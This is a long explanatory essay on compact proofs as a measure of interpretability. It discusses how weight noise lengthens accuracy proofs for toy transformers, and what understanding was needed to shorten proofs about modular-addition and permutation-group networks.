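The researchers worked out the mechanism first and then designed the strategies around it, so it is no surprise that every short proof in the collection draws on the explanation. The experiment was not set up to find a short proof that doesn't use it. The 100 sub-cubic strategies are all combinations of the same three choices, so they are closer to variants of a few ideas than to 100 independent attempts. A direct test would give the weights to people, or to a search program, without the explanation and see how short a proof they could find.

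The closest thing to a control is the set of strategies that drop a trick such as mean+diff but keep the proof about the same length. Their bounds are much looser, which shows that some ways of getting a short proof fail without certain insights, but can't show that all of them do.

Showing that shorter proofs need more understanding would require a lower bound on proof length, meaning a theorem that any proof shorter than a given length that establishes an accuracy bound above a given level must use the mechanism. Nobody has proved such a theorem for these networks, and nobody can yet state one precisely, because there is no agreed definition of what it means for a proof to use an explanation.

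Nobody knows how short the proofs could get, either. Gross told Filan that the proper comparison would be with the best possible proofs, but that he hadn't done the calculation and there may be tricks for the shortest proofs that nobody has found. He suggested that, at best, a proof's length might grow in proportion to the number of weights. The sub-cubic proofs take about 250 operations for each of the network's 8,320 weights, so there could be much shorter proofs that are unlike any in the collection.

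Where the savings come from also counts against the bold version of the claim. The step from brute force to the cubic proof needed only the insight about attending to a single token, and it halves the length 22 times. Everything else the researchers knew halved it another four times. Gross told Filan that he expects something similar in large language models. He said that merging inputs the model treats almost identically would probably leave a meaningful bound, whereas most existing interpretability that goes beyond this would leave no meaningful bound at all.

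A defender of the thesis can answer that the last four halvings are the real test. Gross and colleagues report that the sub-cubic proofs need the entire explanation to give a non-vacuous bound. Their evidence suggests that each further reduction requires more understanding than the one before. This supports a link between length and understanding near the short end of the range, though only for the kinds of proof they tried.

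Their best argument comes from the copying table, the part they failed to shorten. A perfect copying table for 64 tokens would have rank 64, but the information passes through vectors of only 32 numbers, so the real table's rank can't exceed 32. The researchers don't know how the weights fit 64 tokens into 32 dimensions so that the right token still scores highest, and they think this gap in their understanding is partly why they found no way to check the table with less computation. Gross told Filan that whenever he gets stuck shortening a proof, including proofs about later networks, he looks again and finds that he hadn't understood that part.

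This is real evidence, because if short proofs were easy to get without understanding, someone would probably have found a trick by now that shortens the proof for some poorly understood part. But the same people decide, after the fact, both whether a part resists shortening and whether they understand it. If they judge their understanding by whether they can shorten the proof, the claim is true by definition. For an independent test, researchers could predict what altering the weights will do, and someone could then check whether those who predict best also write the shortest proofs.

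The evidence that short proofs *provide* understanding is weaker. In one of the paper's examples, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row hardly changes the bound, so the table can't depend much on the last token. Gross and colleagues also suggest running all the strategies on a network to see which gives the tightest bound. If subtracting an average first improves the result, the rows of the matrix must have a lot in common. A computer could make this comparison without human help, and the results would show where a network has structure, though not what the structure is for. The researchers acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights.

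### Proof length as a score for explanations

Even if short proofs don't strictly require understanding, their length might still be a good way to grade explanations. Gross argued to Filan that it is, because other scores are too easy to cheat. In causal scrubbing, researchers randomise everything that is irrelevant according to an explanation and see whether the network behaves the same way. "The whole network" then passes as a perfect explanation, because it leaves nothing to randomise. Penalising an explanation for each component it includes doesn't help much, since someone could declare the whole network to be one component. With compact proofs, this explanation amounts to the brute-force proof and gets the worst possible score for length.

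In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi examined how well four interpretability methods take account of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good theory. They found compact proofs promising, largely because they measure accuracy and simplicity together, using the tightness of the bound for accuracy and the computation needed to check the proof for simplicity. They added that non-vacuous bounds generally require a mechanistic explanation, but based this on the existing experiments. Jaburi isn't an outside judge, since he contributed the text of one of the proofs in the 2024 paper.

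Their framework also suggests an objection. Simplicity can mean the number of things an explanation posits, the number of bits needed to write it down, or the length of the shortest program that generates it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that these measures can rank the same explanations differently, and they consider it an open question which one to use for interpretability. The computation needed to check a proof is another measure, and it isn't obviously the right one. They also count fruitfulness, the ability to predict things the explanation wasn't built to explain, among the most important virtues of an explanation. But correct predictions about other networks don't count in favor of a proof about one network and one range of inputs.

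A more practical problem is that error terms take up essentially all of the length of these proofs, as Gross told Filan. Checking that an idealised version of the network would give the right answers takes very little space. Most of the proof establishes that the real network is close enough to that version. Two people could therefore understand the mechanism equally well and still write proofs of very different lengths, because one of them knows a shorter way to limit the errors.

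Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. A proof would have to cover the processes of growth and also show that nothing in the body acts as a poison. He said current interpretability does horribly by this standard, but most of it aims to discover structure rather than guarantee behaviour.

Other recent work separates properties that a single measure of length combines. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) proposes to improve explanations by reducing their description length, but acknowledges that standard complexity is a poor model of humans because it assumes unlimited computing capacity. Proof length does account for computation, but only the computation a machine does to check the proof. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), which is about mathematical proofs written by language models, scores conciseness, computational ease and cognitive simplicity separately.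 Counting operations is closest to scoring computational ease, which is how well a proof avoids enumeration and heavy calculation. An operation count measures little of how hard the ideas are to follow.

The score also needs bounds that aren't vacuous, which nobody has for language models. *Interactions between crosscoder features* still endorses proof length as a measure of understanding, and tries to build proofs from crosscoders, auxiliary networks trained to describe a model's activity at many layers as a combination of a few features. Even for a language model with 33 million weights, the bound for the whole model would guarantee nothing, and the researchers expect that improving it will generally make the proof longer. Because a score based on the complete proof can't yet be used to tell a good explanation of such a model from a bad one, they look at the separate error terms, which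 still show where the explanation falls short.

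## Why does noise in the weights make proofs longer?

Error terms fill most of a compact proof. In the toy networks, the ones that are hardest to reduce come from the small numbers left in the weights after researchers subtract every pattern they know. Gross and colleagues call these leftovers *structureless noise*. Deleting the noise hardly changes the network's answers, but a proof has to cover the network as trained, noise included. It must therefore establish that the noise never does serious harm, which adds a lot to its length.

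### What is left of the attention-score table

The attention-score table is the product of four matrices. The first holds a vector of 32 numbers for each possible last token, and the fourth holds one for each token that the head might attend to. The two in the middle are 32-by-32 matrices that belong to the head. Computing the product takes 262,144 multiplications, although the matrices contain only 6,144 numbers. A proof whose length is proportional to the number of weights, which Gross thinks may be the shortest possible, is long enough to use every one of these numbers but too short to compute the product.

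Filan asked Gross why one shouldn't just multiply the matrices out, since this takes so little computation compared with running the network on every input. Gross conceded that it isn't that bad, even with a vocabulary of 50,000. The bigger problem arises when a network has nonlinear units between its matrices. There is then no single product to compute, and going through all the ways the units might respond takes about as long as brute force. The toy network lets researchers study the noise without this complication.

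To avoid computing the full product, the researchers split each matrix into rank-one parts and a remainder. They took two rank-one parts out of each outer matrix and one out of each inner matrix. Expanding the product then gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 36 smaller products, one for each way of picking a piece from every matrix. If any of the four pieces has rank one, so does their product, which then takes little compute. This is true of 35 of the products. The last one is the product of the four remainders, which is the noise.

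As before, the program only has to bound the difference between two entries in the same row. In the network the researchers inspected, the largest such difference in the noise is 1.85. The attention score rises by about 7 from one token to the next (before the head divides it by √32), so the noise can shift the head's preference by up to about a quarter of that amount.

### From 1.85 to 2,732

Gross and colleagues tried several ways of bounding this difference without computing the whole product. The last column of the table gives each bound in steps from one token to the next.

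| Method | Limit on the difference | Token steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply everything out (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Remove the first two singular directions from all four matrices, multiply them into two, then use the row-diff trick | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiply the four matrices into two, then use the row-diff trick | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
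| Row-diff trick, one matrix at a time | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 | 391 |

Only the last two methods keep the work proportional to the number of weights. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. It is never smaller than the largest singular value, so it can serve as an upper limit on that value, and a program can compute it by reading the matrix once. The researchers knew of no better limit that a checker can always verify faster than it can do the full decomposition.

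The last row shows how errors compound. The largest singular values of the four remainders are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, while their Frobenius norms are about 10, 4, 4 and 10. Each norm overstates the singular value by a factor of less than three, which would be tolerable for one matrix. But the program has to multiply the four limits together, so it overstates the product by a factor of about sixty.

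A limit of 2,732 is useless, because the whole table spans only 63 token steps. A limit of 97 is better, but it still forces the program to assume that a token 14 below the maximum might get as much attention as the maximum itself. The program can then count a sequence as correct only if every other token either equals the maximum or is at least that far below it, which is true of about 40% of sequences. The program often needs a gap of about three anyway, and adding this lowers the share to about 32%.

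This rough count comes close to the actual result. The proof that handles the attention scores one matrix at a time guarantees 31.6% accuracy on average, compared with 70.2% for the proof that multiplies the table out. In their main text, Gross and colleagues describe the bound from approximating each matrix separately as trivial, but their results show that it isn't always vacuous. Even so, noise equal to a quarter of a token step lowers the bound by more than half.

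### Why small errors add up

An invented example shows where the gap between actual and worst-case noise comes from. Each entry in a product of four matrices is a sum of terms, and each term is the product of one number from each matrix. If each inner dimension is 32, there are 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 terms. Suppose every number in the matrices is 1 or −1, so every term is also 1 or −1.

If the signs of the 32,768 terms are random, most of the terms cancel, and the sum is typically about 181, the square root of the number of terms. (The terms share numbers, so they aren't fully independent, but any two are uncorrelated, which is enough for the square root to hold.) If all the terms have the same sign, the total is 32,768. A checker that uses only the size of the numbers has to allow for this total, which is about 181 times the typical one.

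A checker can set a tighter limit if it knows more about each matrix. A 32-by-32 matrix of random signs has a largest singular value of about 11, compared with 32 if the signs line up perfectly. Knowing this value for the two middle matrices lets the checker rule out perfect alignment and limit the total to about 4,096. That is still 23 times the typical size, because the limit allows for each matrix sending its output in exactly the direction that the next matrix amplifies most. These directions rarely match in random matrices, but to confirm this the checker has to compare neighbouring matrices, which soon requires multiplying them.

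The problem gets worse in larger networks. Each additional matrix in the chain multiplies the typical total by √32, or about 5.7, and the worst case by 32. With an inner dimension of 4,096 instead of 32, the worst case for four matrices is about 262,000 times the typical total.

### Proving that nothing is there

Proving that a matrix contains no harmful pattern requires excluding every possible one, whereas proving that it contains a particular pattern is easy, because one can write the pattern down and have the checker look for it. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows, which would require ruling out every poison in the body, even those that kill in tiny doses. In a network, the poison would be an arrangement of signs that makes the small errors add up.

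Gross's simplest mathematical example is a collection of random vectors in a high-dimensional space. Any two are almost certain to be nearly perpendicular. But proving this for a particular collection requires taking the dot product of every pair, and 50,000 vectors form 1.25 billion pairs. Gross said that doing this faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless one chooses the vectors systematically instead of at random.

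Taking all these dot products is the same as multiplying two matrices, and computer scientists have long studied how quickly one can check such a product. Suppose someone claims that AB = C for three n × n matrices. The textbook way to compute AB takes about n³ steps. Freivalds' algorithm, a randomised test from the 1970s, takes only about n² steps because it only multiplies matrices by vectors. The checker picks a random vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br and then A(Br), and compares the result with Cr.

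A correct product always passes, but a wrong one can pass too. If a row of AB − C is (1, −1), the two errors cancel when r is (1, 1) and show up when r is (1, 0). A wrong product passes a single test with probability at most one half. If every number in r is fixed except the one that multiplies a wrong entry, switching that number from 0 to 1 changes the result by exactly the size of the error, so at most one of the two choices can give zero. After twenty independent tests, the chance of missing an error is below one in a million. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on checking language-model computations done by someone else, describes a version that draws the numbers in r from a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. A single test then misses an error with probability at most one divided by the size of the field.

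*Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (2023) describes removing some or all of the randomness from this test as a key goal of research on derandomisation. *On Nondeterministic Derandomization of Freivalds' Algorithm* (Künnemann, 2018) reports that refined versions of the test need only about log n random bits. A checker could therefore avoid random choices by trying every setting of those bits, but there are about n settings and each test takes n² steps, so the total is back to n³.

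*Deterministic Verification and Computation of Real Matrix Products* (Chen, 2026) proves that no such shortcut exists for matrices of real numbers. Any procedure that uses arithmetic and comparisons and is right on every input needs, up to constant factors, at least as many steps as the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication implies. The proof turns any such checker into a way to multiply matrices. If A changes slightly in a direction U and B changes slightly in a direction V, their product changes by the effect of each change alone plus a joint effect, which is exactly UV. Chen shows how to recover this joint effect, to any desired accuracy, from the tests the checker makes before accepting a correct product. This takes at most 30 times as many multiplications as the check has steps, so a fast checker would also give a fast way to multiply.

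The size of the gap depends on how fast matrix multiplication can be. Chen takes the best possible exponent to be 9/4, from an OpenAI preprint, and concludes that certainty requires at least about n^2.25 steps, compared with n² for Freivalds' test. For matrices with 50,000 rows, that is about 15 times as many steps, ignoring constant factors.

This result bears on noise because, as Künnemann showed, checking that two matrices cancel completely, so that their product contains only zeros, is in general as hard as checking any other claimed product. But a proof about a network only has to show that the noise is small, not that it is exactly zero, and only for one set of weights, whereas Chen's theorem covers checkers that must handle every possible matrix.

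Whoever writes a compact proof can also prepare extra data to help the checker, called a certificate, because the work of finding a proof doesn't count towards its length. Künnemann asked whether a certificate could let a checker verify a matrix product with certainty in about n² steps, and left the question open. Chen's checker gets no certificate, so his theorem is a good reason not to expect a general shortcut for noise, but it doesn't rule out a short proof about a particular network.

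### Is it really noise?

Gross and colleagues tested whether the remainders are as random as they look. The entries of the four remainder matrices are distributed almost normally. They shuffled the entries at random, multiplied the four matrices together, and repeated this 100 times. The largest difference within a row of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13. Drawing new entries from a normal distribution gave almost the same result. The network's own value, 1.85, is about four standard deviations above that average, which would hardly ever happen by chance.

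The noise in this network has some pattern, and the pattern makes it larger. The errors tend to be biggest where both the last token and the attended token are large. The researchers suggest that this reflects the training data. In random sequences, the gap between the maximum and the next-largest number tends to be wider when the maximum is large, so noise does less harm in those sequences and training has less effect on it. They did not report a test of this hypothesis.

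The finding concerns a single network. Across all 151 networks, the largest difference averages 1.99 with a standard deviation of 0.68, so many of the networks may be closer to what chance would produce. Checking this would require running the same replacement experiment on each network.

The pattern in the noise is not what makes the proof long. It accounts for the difference between 1.31 and 1.85, while the methods that need little computation give limits of 97 and 2,732. The Frobenius norm depends only on the size of the entries, so rearranging them at random would not change the limit of 2,732. Writing a short proof would be about as hard for a network with perfectly random noise.

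This complicates the idea that a proof is hard to shorten wherever its author lacks understanding. Gross told Filan that the researchers have definitely found the main structure of the toy networks. He thought they might still be missing subtle details about which coincidences keep the noise from growing more than it does. Gross and colleagues speculate that, in many cases, there is no short, human-interpretable explanation of why random errors don't compound from layer to layer. If they are right, part of a proof's length depends on how much noise the network has, and understanding the mechanism better won't shorten that part.

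The facts that did help with the noise were structural, and no one would call them concepts. The limit of 5.67 depends on the observation that, after one removes the first two singular directions, the tokens' vectors differ little from one another along any single coordinate. The proof works without anyone knowing what the coordinates stand for. One can still argue that not knowing why the noise stays small is a gap in understanding.

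### Changing the network

If accounting for the noise would make a proof too long, one option is to remove the noise. Gross told Filan in 2025 that he was advising projects that fine-tune networks to suppress the noise until a proof becomes possible. In the toy network, one could replace the attention-score table with its rank-one part, which Gross thinks would improve performance. The short proof would then apply to the altered network, not the original.

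Gross thinks this is worth accepting only where the stakes are extremely high. He doesn't expect proofs to do much more than merge nearly identical inputs if developers deploy models without making them easier to interpret. He sees no fundamental obstacle to proofs about larger models if their developers are willing to change them, though he expects it to take a lot of work.

Suppressing noise works only if the noise does nothing. In a larger network, numbers that are noise for one calculation may be essential to another, and shrinking them would damage that calculation. For these cases, Gross suggested rearranging the network so that whatever now happens to work on average works systematically.

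The toy network's dimensions can illustrate the idea. Suppose one wants 64 vectors of length one in 32 dimensions that overlap as little as possible. The overlap of two vectors is the size of their dot product. If the vectors are random, the largest overlap among the 2,016 pairs is almost always above 0.5, and finding it takes a dot product for each pair. Suppose instead that 32 of the vectors point along the coordinate axes and the other 32 have entries of 1/√32 or −1/√32, with the signs taken from a Hadamard matrix, a standard pattern of plus and minus signs whose rows are perpendicular. Every pair then overlaps by 0 or 1/√32, about 0.18. A mathematician can prove this once for the pattern, and the checker only has to confirm that the 2,048 numbers follow it.

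The vectors in a trained network also carry information, such as the size of each token, and any rearrangement would have to preserve it. Gross presented the idea as a direction for research and gave no example of a network rearranged this way.

### Accepting a small chance of error

The other option is to keep the network and give up certainty. Filan suggested computing a random sample of the product's entries and inferring that the rest are small. In the toy network, computing one entry takes about 2,000 multiplications. If 300 randomly chosen entries are all small, one can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the entries are large.

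Gross liked the proposal and said he had been looking for someone to work on it with. He pointed out that several paths through a network can share a matrix, so it isn't obvious whether to reuse one path's samples for another, or how to combine the resulting estimates. He thought the proposal resembled heuristic arguments, which give estimates where no proof is available. Like testing a network on random inputs, sampling can miss a rare but disastrous error. One per cent of the attention-score table is about 41 entries, and such an error could be in any of them.

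Künnemann found a way around this weakness for products of integer matrices. A deterministic procedure can detect between 1 and n wrong entries in little more than n² steps. If it misses a wrong product, more than n entries must be wrong, so checking about n random entries will probably find one. The hard case for a deterministic checker is a large number of errors that cancel each other, not a single error. The method doesn't carry over directly to a network, where almost every entry of the noise is nonzero and the question is how large the entries are.

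Random combinations of entries, as in Freivalds' test, are better suited to measuring size. Multiplying the noise by a vector of random signs gives one number per row, whose square equals, on average, the sum of that row's squared entries. The vector can be multiplied by the four remainder matrices one after another, which takes 6,144 multiplications. In the inspected network, the Frobenius norm of the noise is about 12, so the typical length of its 64 rows is 12/√64 = 1.5. Two entries in a row of that length can differ by at most 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1.

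This is close to the true maximum of 1.85 and far below the limit of 97 from the row-diff trick. A reliable estimate for every row takes dozens of random vectors, so with only 64 tokens the method saves no work compared with multiplying out the matrices. With 50,000 tokens and 100 random vectors, it would take about 250 times less work. None of the 102 strategies in the 2024 paper uses randomness in this way. A strategy that did would not be a strict proof, because an unlucky choice of vectors could make the noise look smaller than it is.

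## What had to be understood to shorten proofs about networks with nonlinear layers?

Most networks have layers of nonlinear units between their matrices, so a proof about them can't just multiply the matrices together, as proofs about the max-of-four networks can. One common unit, the ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

Two studies from 2024 found ways to shorten proofs about networks with a ReLU layer, one for networks that add numbers and the other for networks that combine permutations. In both, researchers discovered that when the inputs change and the correct answer changes with them, the neurons swap roles. The output is a sum over neurons, and the order of the terms doesn't affect the sum, so a proof can treat many inputs as one.

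### Addition on a circle

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied small transformers that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The networks add all 3,481 possible pairs correctly. Their attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. The rest of each network is a table that turns each number into a vector, a layer of 512 ReLU neurons, and a table that turns the neurons' outputs into 59 logits.

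Earlier researchers had already described most of the mechanism. The network places each number on a circle, with a at the angle ka. The constant k is a whole number of turns divided by 59, and this whole number is the frequency. The network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely uses four frequencies: 12, 18, 21 and 22. It averages the points for a and b, which gives a point in the direction k(a + b)/2, half the angle it needs. The ReLU layer then doubles the angle, and the output table gives each candidate answer c a score proportional to

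|cos(k(a − b)/2)| × cos(k(a + b − c))

The first factor measures how far the averaged point lies from the centre of the circle, and the second is largest when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues described this procedure in 2023 and named it the "pizza" algorithm.

They had confirmed that the layer doubles the angle by running it on every pair of inputs, which amounts to a brute-force proof for that layer. Nobody had explained how 512 units that only set negative numbers to zero could double an angle.

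### One rectangle per neuron

Yip and colleagues found three regularities in the weights. Almost every neuron responds mainly to one frequency and affects the output mainly at that frequency. Each neuron also has a phase φ, an offset that determines where on the circle it responds most. Its phase on the output side is almost exactly twice its phase on the input side. The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread around the whole circle.

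Leaving aside the factor that depends on a − b, a neuron with phase φ contributes a multiple of

ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(kc + 2φ)

to the logit of c. If one plots this expression against φ, each neuron supplies one point on the curve. Its phase gives the position of the point, and the strength of its weights acts as the width of a rectangle whose height is the value there. Adding up the neurons therefore adds up rectangles under a curve, which is how a computer approximates an integral. With infinitely many neurons, the sum would be exact:

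∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

where φ runs over a full circle. The right-hand side is the score the network needs.

The identity follows from a change of variable. Let θ = φ + k(a + b)/2. The curve repeats after a full turn, so moving the starting point leaves the area unchanged, and the expression under the integral becomes

ReLU[cos θ] × cos(2θ − k(a + b − c))

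The second cosine splits into a part with cos 2θ and a part with sin 2θ. The sine part cancels because ReLU[cos θ] has the same value at θ and −θ. This leaves cos(k(a + b − c)) times an integral that doesn't involve a, b or c and equals ⅔. Gross told Filan that one then only has to show that this integral is positive, and that the argument hardly depends on which nonlinearity the network uses.

### A bound that reads each neuron once

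A real network has a finite number of neurons, so its sum differs from the integral. To bound the difference, Yip and colleagues split ReLU(x) into x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 part is linear and easy to tabulate. For the |x|/2 part, the curve has a slope of at most 2 for any a, b and c, so it differs from a rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. If the phase lies in the middle of a rectangle of width w, that rectangle's error is at most w²/2.

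The proof adds up these limits and a small allowance for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases. Neither the limits nor the allowance depends on the inputs, so a single pass over the neurons covers every pair. Enumeration would take about 1.8 million evaluations, one for each of 512 neurons on each of 3,481 pairs.

The table gives the errors as a share of the integral's average size. An error of 1 would be no better than assuming that this half of the layer outputs zero.

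| Frequency | Actual error | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The bounds are non-vacuous but more than ten times the actual errors. They also bound the error of one component, not the network's accuracy, and they leave out the nonlinear layer's constant offsets and the paths that bypass the layer, among other terms. Yip and colleagues listed what a complete proof would still need and left it to future work.

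The same pattern appeared in many of the other networks they trained. Of 151 networks that differed only in random seed, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. The researchers computed bounds for these 100, which gave 358 combinations of network and frequency. In 295 of these combinations, the actual errors were all small, and the median bound was 47% of what one would get by assuming an output of zero. The phases were roughly evenly spaced in only 54 of the 100 networks.

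### Why do the errors cancel?

Yip and colleagues attribute the gap between the bound and the actual error to their own incomplete understanding. If the rectangles overestimate the area in one place and underestimate it in the next, the errors partly cancel. The researchers knew of no efficient way to calculate this cancellation, so the proof has to treat the errors as if they all add up. Gross similarly told Filan that they know which points the network uses, but not why those points give such a good approximation.

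A rough calculation suggests that the network's phases and weights fit together in a way that the proof doesn't use. For frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases average 0.054 radians, with a standard deviation of 0.049, so the phases are spaced only slightly more evenly than random points would be. But about 116 equally weighted neurons at random phases would typically produce a relative error of about 0.26, and the network's error is 0.05. The error is therefore several times smaller than chance would produce, whereas the structureless noise in the max-of-four network was somewhat larger than chance would produce.

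He, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. They trained networks with 512 neurons to add modulo 23, then averaged the sines and cosines of φ, 2φ, 3φ and 4φ over a group of neurons that share a frequency. Every average was close to zero. The curve under the integral is a sum of waves, and each unwanted wave affects the result only through an average of this kind. If the average is zero, the wave has no effect, even when the spacing is uneven. A checker can compute the averages in one pass over the neurons, so a proof that used them might be much tighter without being much longer.

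It isn't clear how many networks this would help with. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) examined groups of neurons with a common frequency and found that their phases are uniformly spread only about half the time. Very wide networks may not need carefully arranged phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network with random phases adds correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows. However, a compact proof about a particular network still has to show that that network's phases are not an unlucky draw.

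### A gap in the pizza account

Examining the nonlinear layer also showed that people had been wrong about how the whole network works. The pizza formula multiplies every score by |cos(k(a − b)/2)|. When k(a − b) is close to half a turn, the two points lie on opposite sides of the circle, their average is near the centre, and the scores at that frequency are almost the same for right and wrong answers. The "clock" algorithm, a rival account of modular addition, has no such factor. The networks with constant attention had been thought to use the pizza algorithm, but the clock formula accounts for 98% of the variation in their logits and the pizza formula for only 86%.

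Yip and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a weak second frequency in each neuron, which is almost always double the main one. A neuron with frequency 12 also responds slightly to 24. The second frequency adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) × cos(k(a + b − c))

which supports the correct answer exactly where the pizza term is weakest. When k(a − b) is half a turn, −cos(k(a − b)) equals 1. When a and b are equal, it is −1, and the term slightly reduces a lead that is already large. The combined scores therefore depend less on a − b than the pizza formula implies.

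### Combining permutations

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, moved from addition to groups. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Their main example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output xy, the single rearrangement with the same effect as doing both. Order matters, so xy usually differs from yx. There are 120² = 14,400 input pairs, and the networks have one layer of 128 ReLU neurons.

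Two earlier teams explained networks of this kind differently. Chughtai and colleagues argued in 2023 that the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix and multiplies the matrices, but they treated the ReLUs as a black box. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that the network works with cosets, which are subsets of the group such as all the rearrangements that send object 2 to place 5. They found that each neuron responds almost identically to every member of certain cosets. According to Wu and colleagues, both teams were right about individual neurons, but neither explained precisely how the neurons combine to produce an answer.

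Shortening the proofs required understanding a set of vectors that every rearrangement of the objects only shuffles. Wu and colleagues call this a ρ-set, where ρ is the rule that assigns a matrix to each rearrangement. For example, five objects can be represented by five perpendicular vectors of equal length in five-dimensional space. Rearranging the objects shuffles the vectors but leaves their sum unchanged. Removing the direction of that sum leaves five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each of the 120 rearrangements still only shuffles them. For the rearrangements of four objects, one ρ-set forms the corners of a tetrahedron, which the researchers could extract directly from the weights of a trained network.

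The network has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of arrows from the set, so five arrows need at least 25 neurons. For the pair b and b′, the output of the neuron is

ReLU[b · ρ(x)a − a · ρ(y)b′]

where a is a fixed vector that all these neurons share. To get the neuron's contribution to the logit of a candidate answer z, the network multiplies this output by −b · ρ(z)b′.

### Why one input can stand for all of them

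The matrix ρ(x) only shuffles the arrows, and the network adds up the contributions of all pairs. One can therefore relabel every b and b′ so that x and y disappear from inside the ReLU, just as the change of variable removed a and b from the integral. The sum becomes

−Σ (b · ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′) × ReLU[a · (b − b′)]

where x⁻¹ is the rearrangement that undoes x. The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which leaves everything in place exactly when z is the correct answer. Wu and colleagues call this property bi-equivariance, because the output keeps the symmetry of the group in each of the two inputs.

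For the set of five arrows, one can read the formula as a system of penalties. The vector a assigns a number to each of the five places. Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 4, 7 and 9. A candidate's score is a constant minus a penalty. Each object that x⁻¹zy⁻¹ moves to a place with a higher number adds the increase to the penalty, and objects that move down add nothing. Swapping the objects in the places numbered 4 and 7 therefore gives a penalty of 3. The correct answer moves no objects, so its penalty is zero. Any other candidate scores lower because it must move at least one object up, since the objects can't all move down. With these numbers, the smallest penalty for a wrong candidate is 1, so the correct answer leads by 1 for every one of the 14,400 inputs.

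### A checker that works with any explanation

To turn this account into a proof, Wu and colleagues wrote a program they call a verifier. It takes three inputs: the network's weights θ, the group G, and a string π that encodes an explanation of the network. It returns a number V that must satisfy

V(θ, G, π) ≤ the network's accuracy

for every possible string, including false ones. If the verifier simply accepted what the string claimed, a string could claim an accuracy of 100% and the verifier would report it. As in the max-of-four proofs, a wrong explanation can then only lower the bound, so the researchers could generate the strings automatically with a fragile clustering method, run it several times for each network, and keep whichever string gave the best result.

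The string labels each neuron with a type of matrix and the arrows it uses. The verifier first checks that the arrows form ρ-sets and that neurons in the same set share a single vector a. From the labels it builds an idealised model, a second network that follows the explanation exactly. It runs this network on only one pair of inputs to find the correct answer's lead, because the symmetry guarantees that the lead is the same for all pairs. For each pair, it then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this bound, the real network must also be right on that pair. The share of pairs that pass this test is a lower bound on the real network's accuracy.

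Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For most of the others it guaranteed nothing, although brute force showed that their accuracy was also close to 100%. When they tried the same approach with a string that described the cosets, the accuracy bound was 0% in every experiment.

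Accuracy was also easier to bound than loss, which takes into account how confident the networks' answers are. When Wu and colleagues adapted the proof to loss, they got no meaningful bounds.

### What the failures revealed

Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that they depart from the explanation in two ways. In some, the vector a differs from neuron to neuron, so the relabelling no longer works. These networks tend to have larger weights and a higher loss, and the researchers suspect that training got stuck at a poor solution. In others, some pairs of arrows have no neuron. The researchers speculate that these networks approximate the full sum using only some of its terms, much as the addition networks approximate an integral.

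In all, 45 networks had one or both of these defects. The other 55 got an average bound of 91.7%. Since the average over all 100 was 50.4%, the bounds for the defective networks must have been close to zero. Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. In A₅, a group of 60 rearrangements, 78% of the networks don't fit the explanation.

Wu and colleagues say they discovered the gaps in their understanding by trying and failing to get useful bounds. By the usual standards they had no reason to suspect gaps, because all 100 networks have the properties that the two earlier teams had described. This is better evidence for a link between proofs and understanding than the max-of-four experiments, because anyone can measure these defects in the weights, whereas the max-of-four researchers judged for themselves whether they understood the part that was hard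 to shorten. However, the link is partly built in, since the verifier requires neurons in the same set to share the vector a and would reject a network without this property even if some other short proof existed.

A failed proof also gives little evidence about whether an explanation is true. The observations about cosets are correct and follow from the ρ-set account, but they led to a bound of 0% because they don't determine enough about the network, such as how strongly a neuron responds to each coset. The worst-case values for everything they don't determine outweigh the correct answer's lead. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary when they turned the coset account into a proof. They regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation and a vacuous bound as only weak evidence against it.

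Standard experiments have the opposite weakness, which is that a wrong explanation can pass them. Stander and colleagues tested the coset account by altering a network, for instance by swapping its two input tables or replacing the ReLUs with absolute values, and the results were consistent with the account. Wu and colleagues repeated the tests on networks that add modulo 53, and the results went in the same direction, even though the account can't apply there. Because 53 is prime, that group has no cosets of the relevant kind. Passing these tests is therefore weak evidence for the coset account, though failing them would have counted against it.

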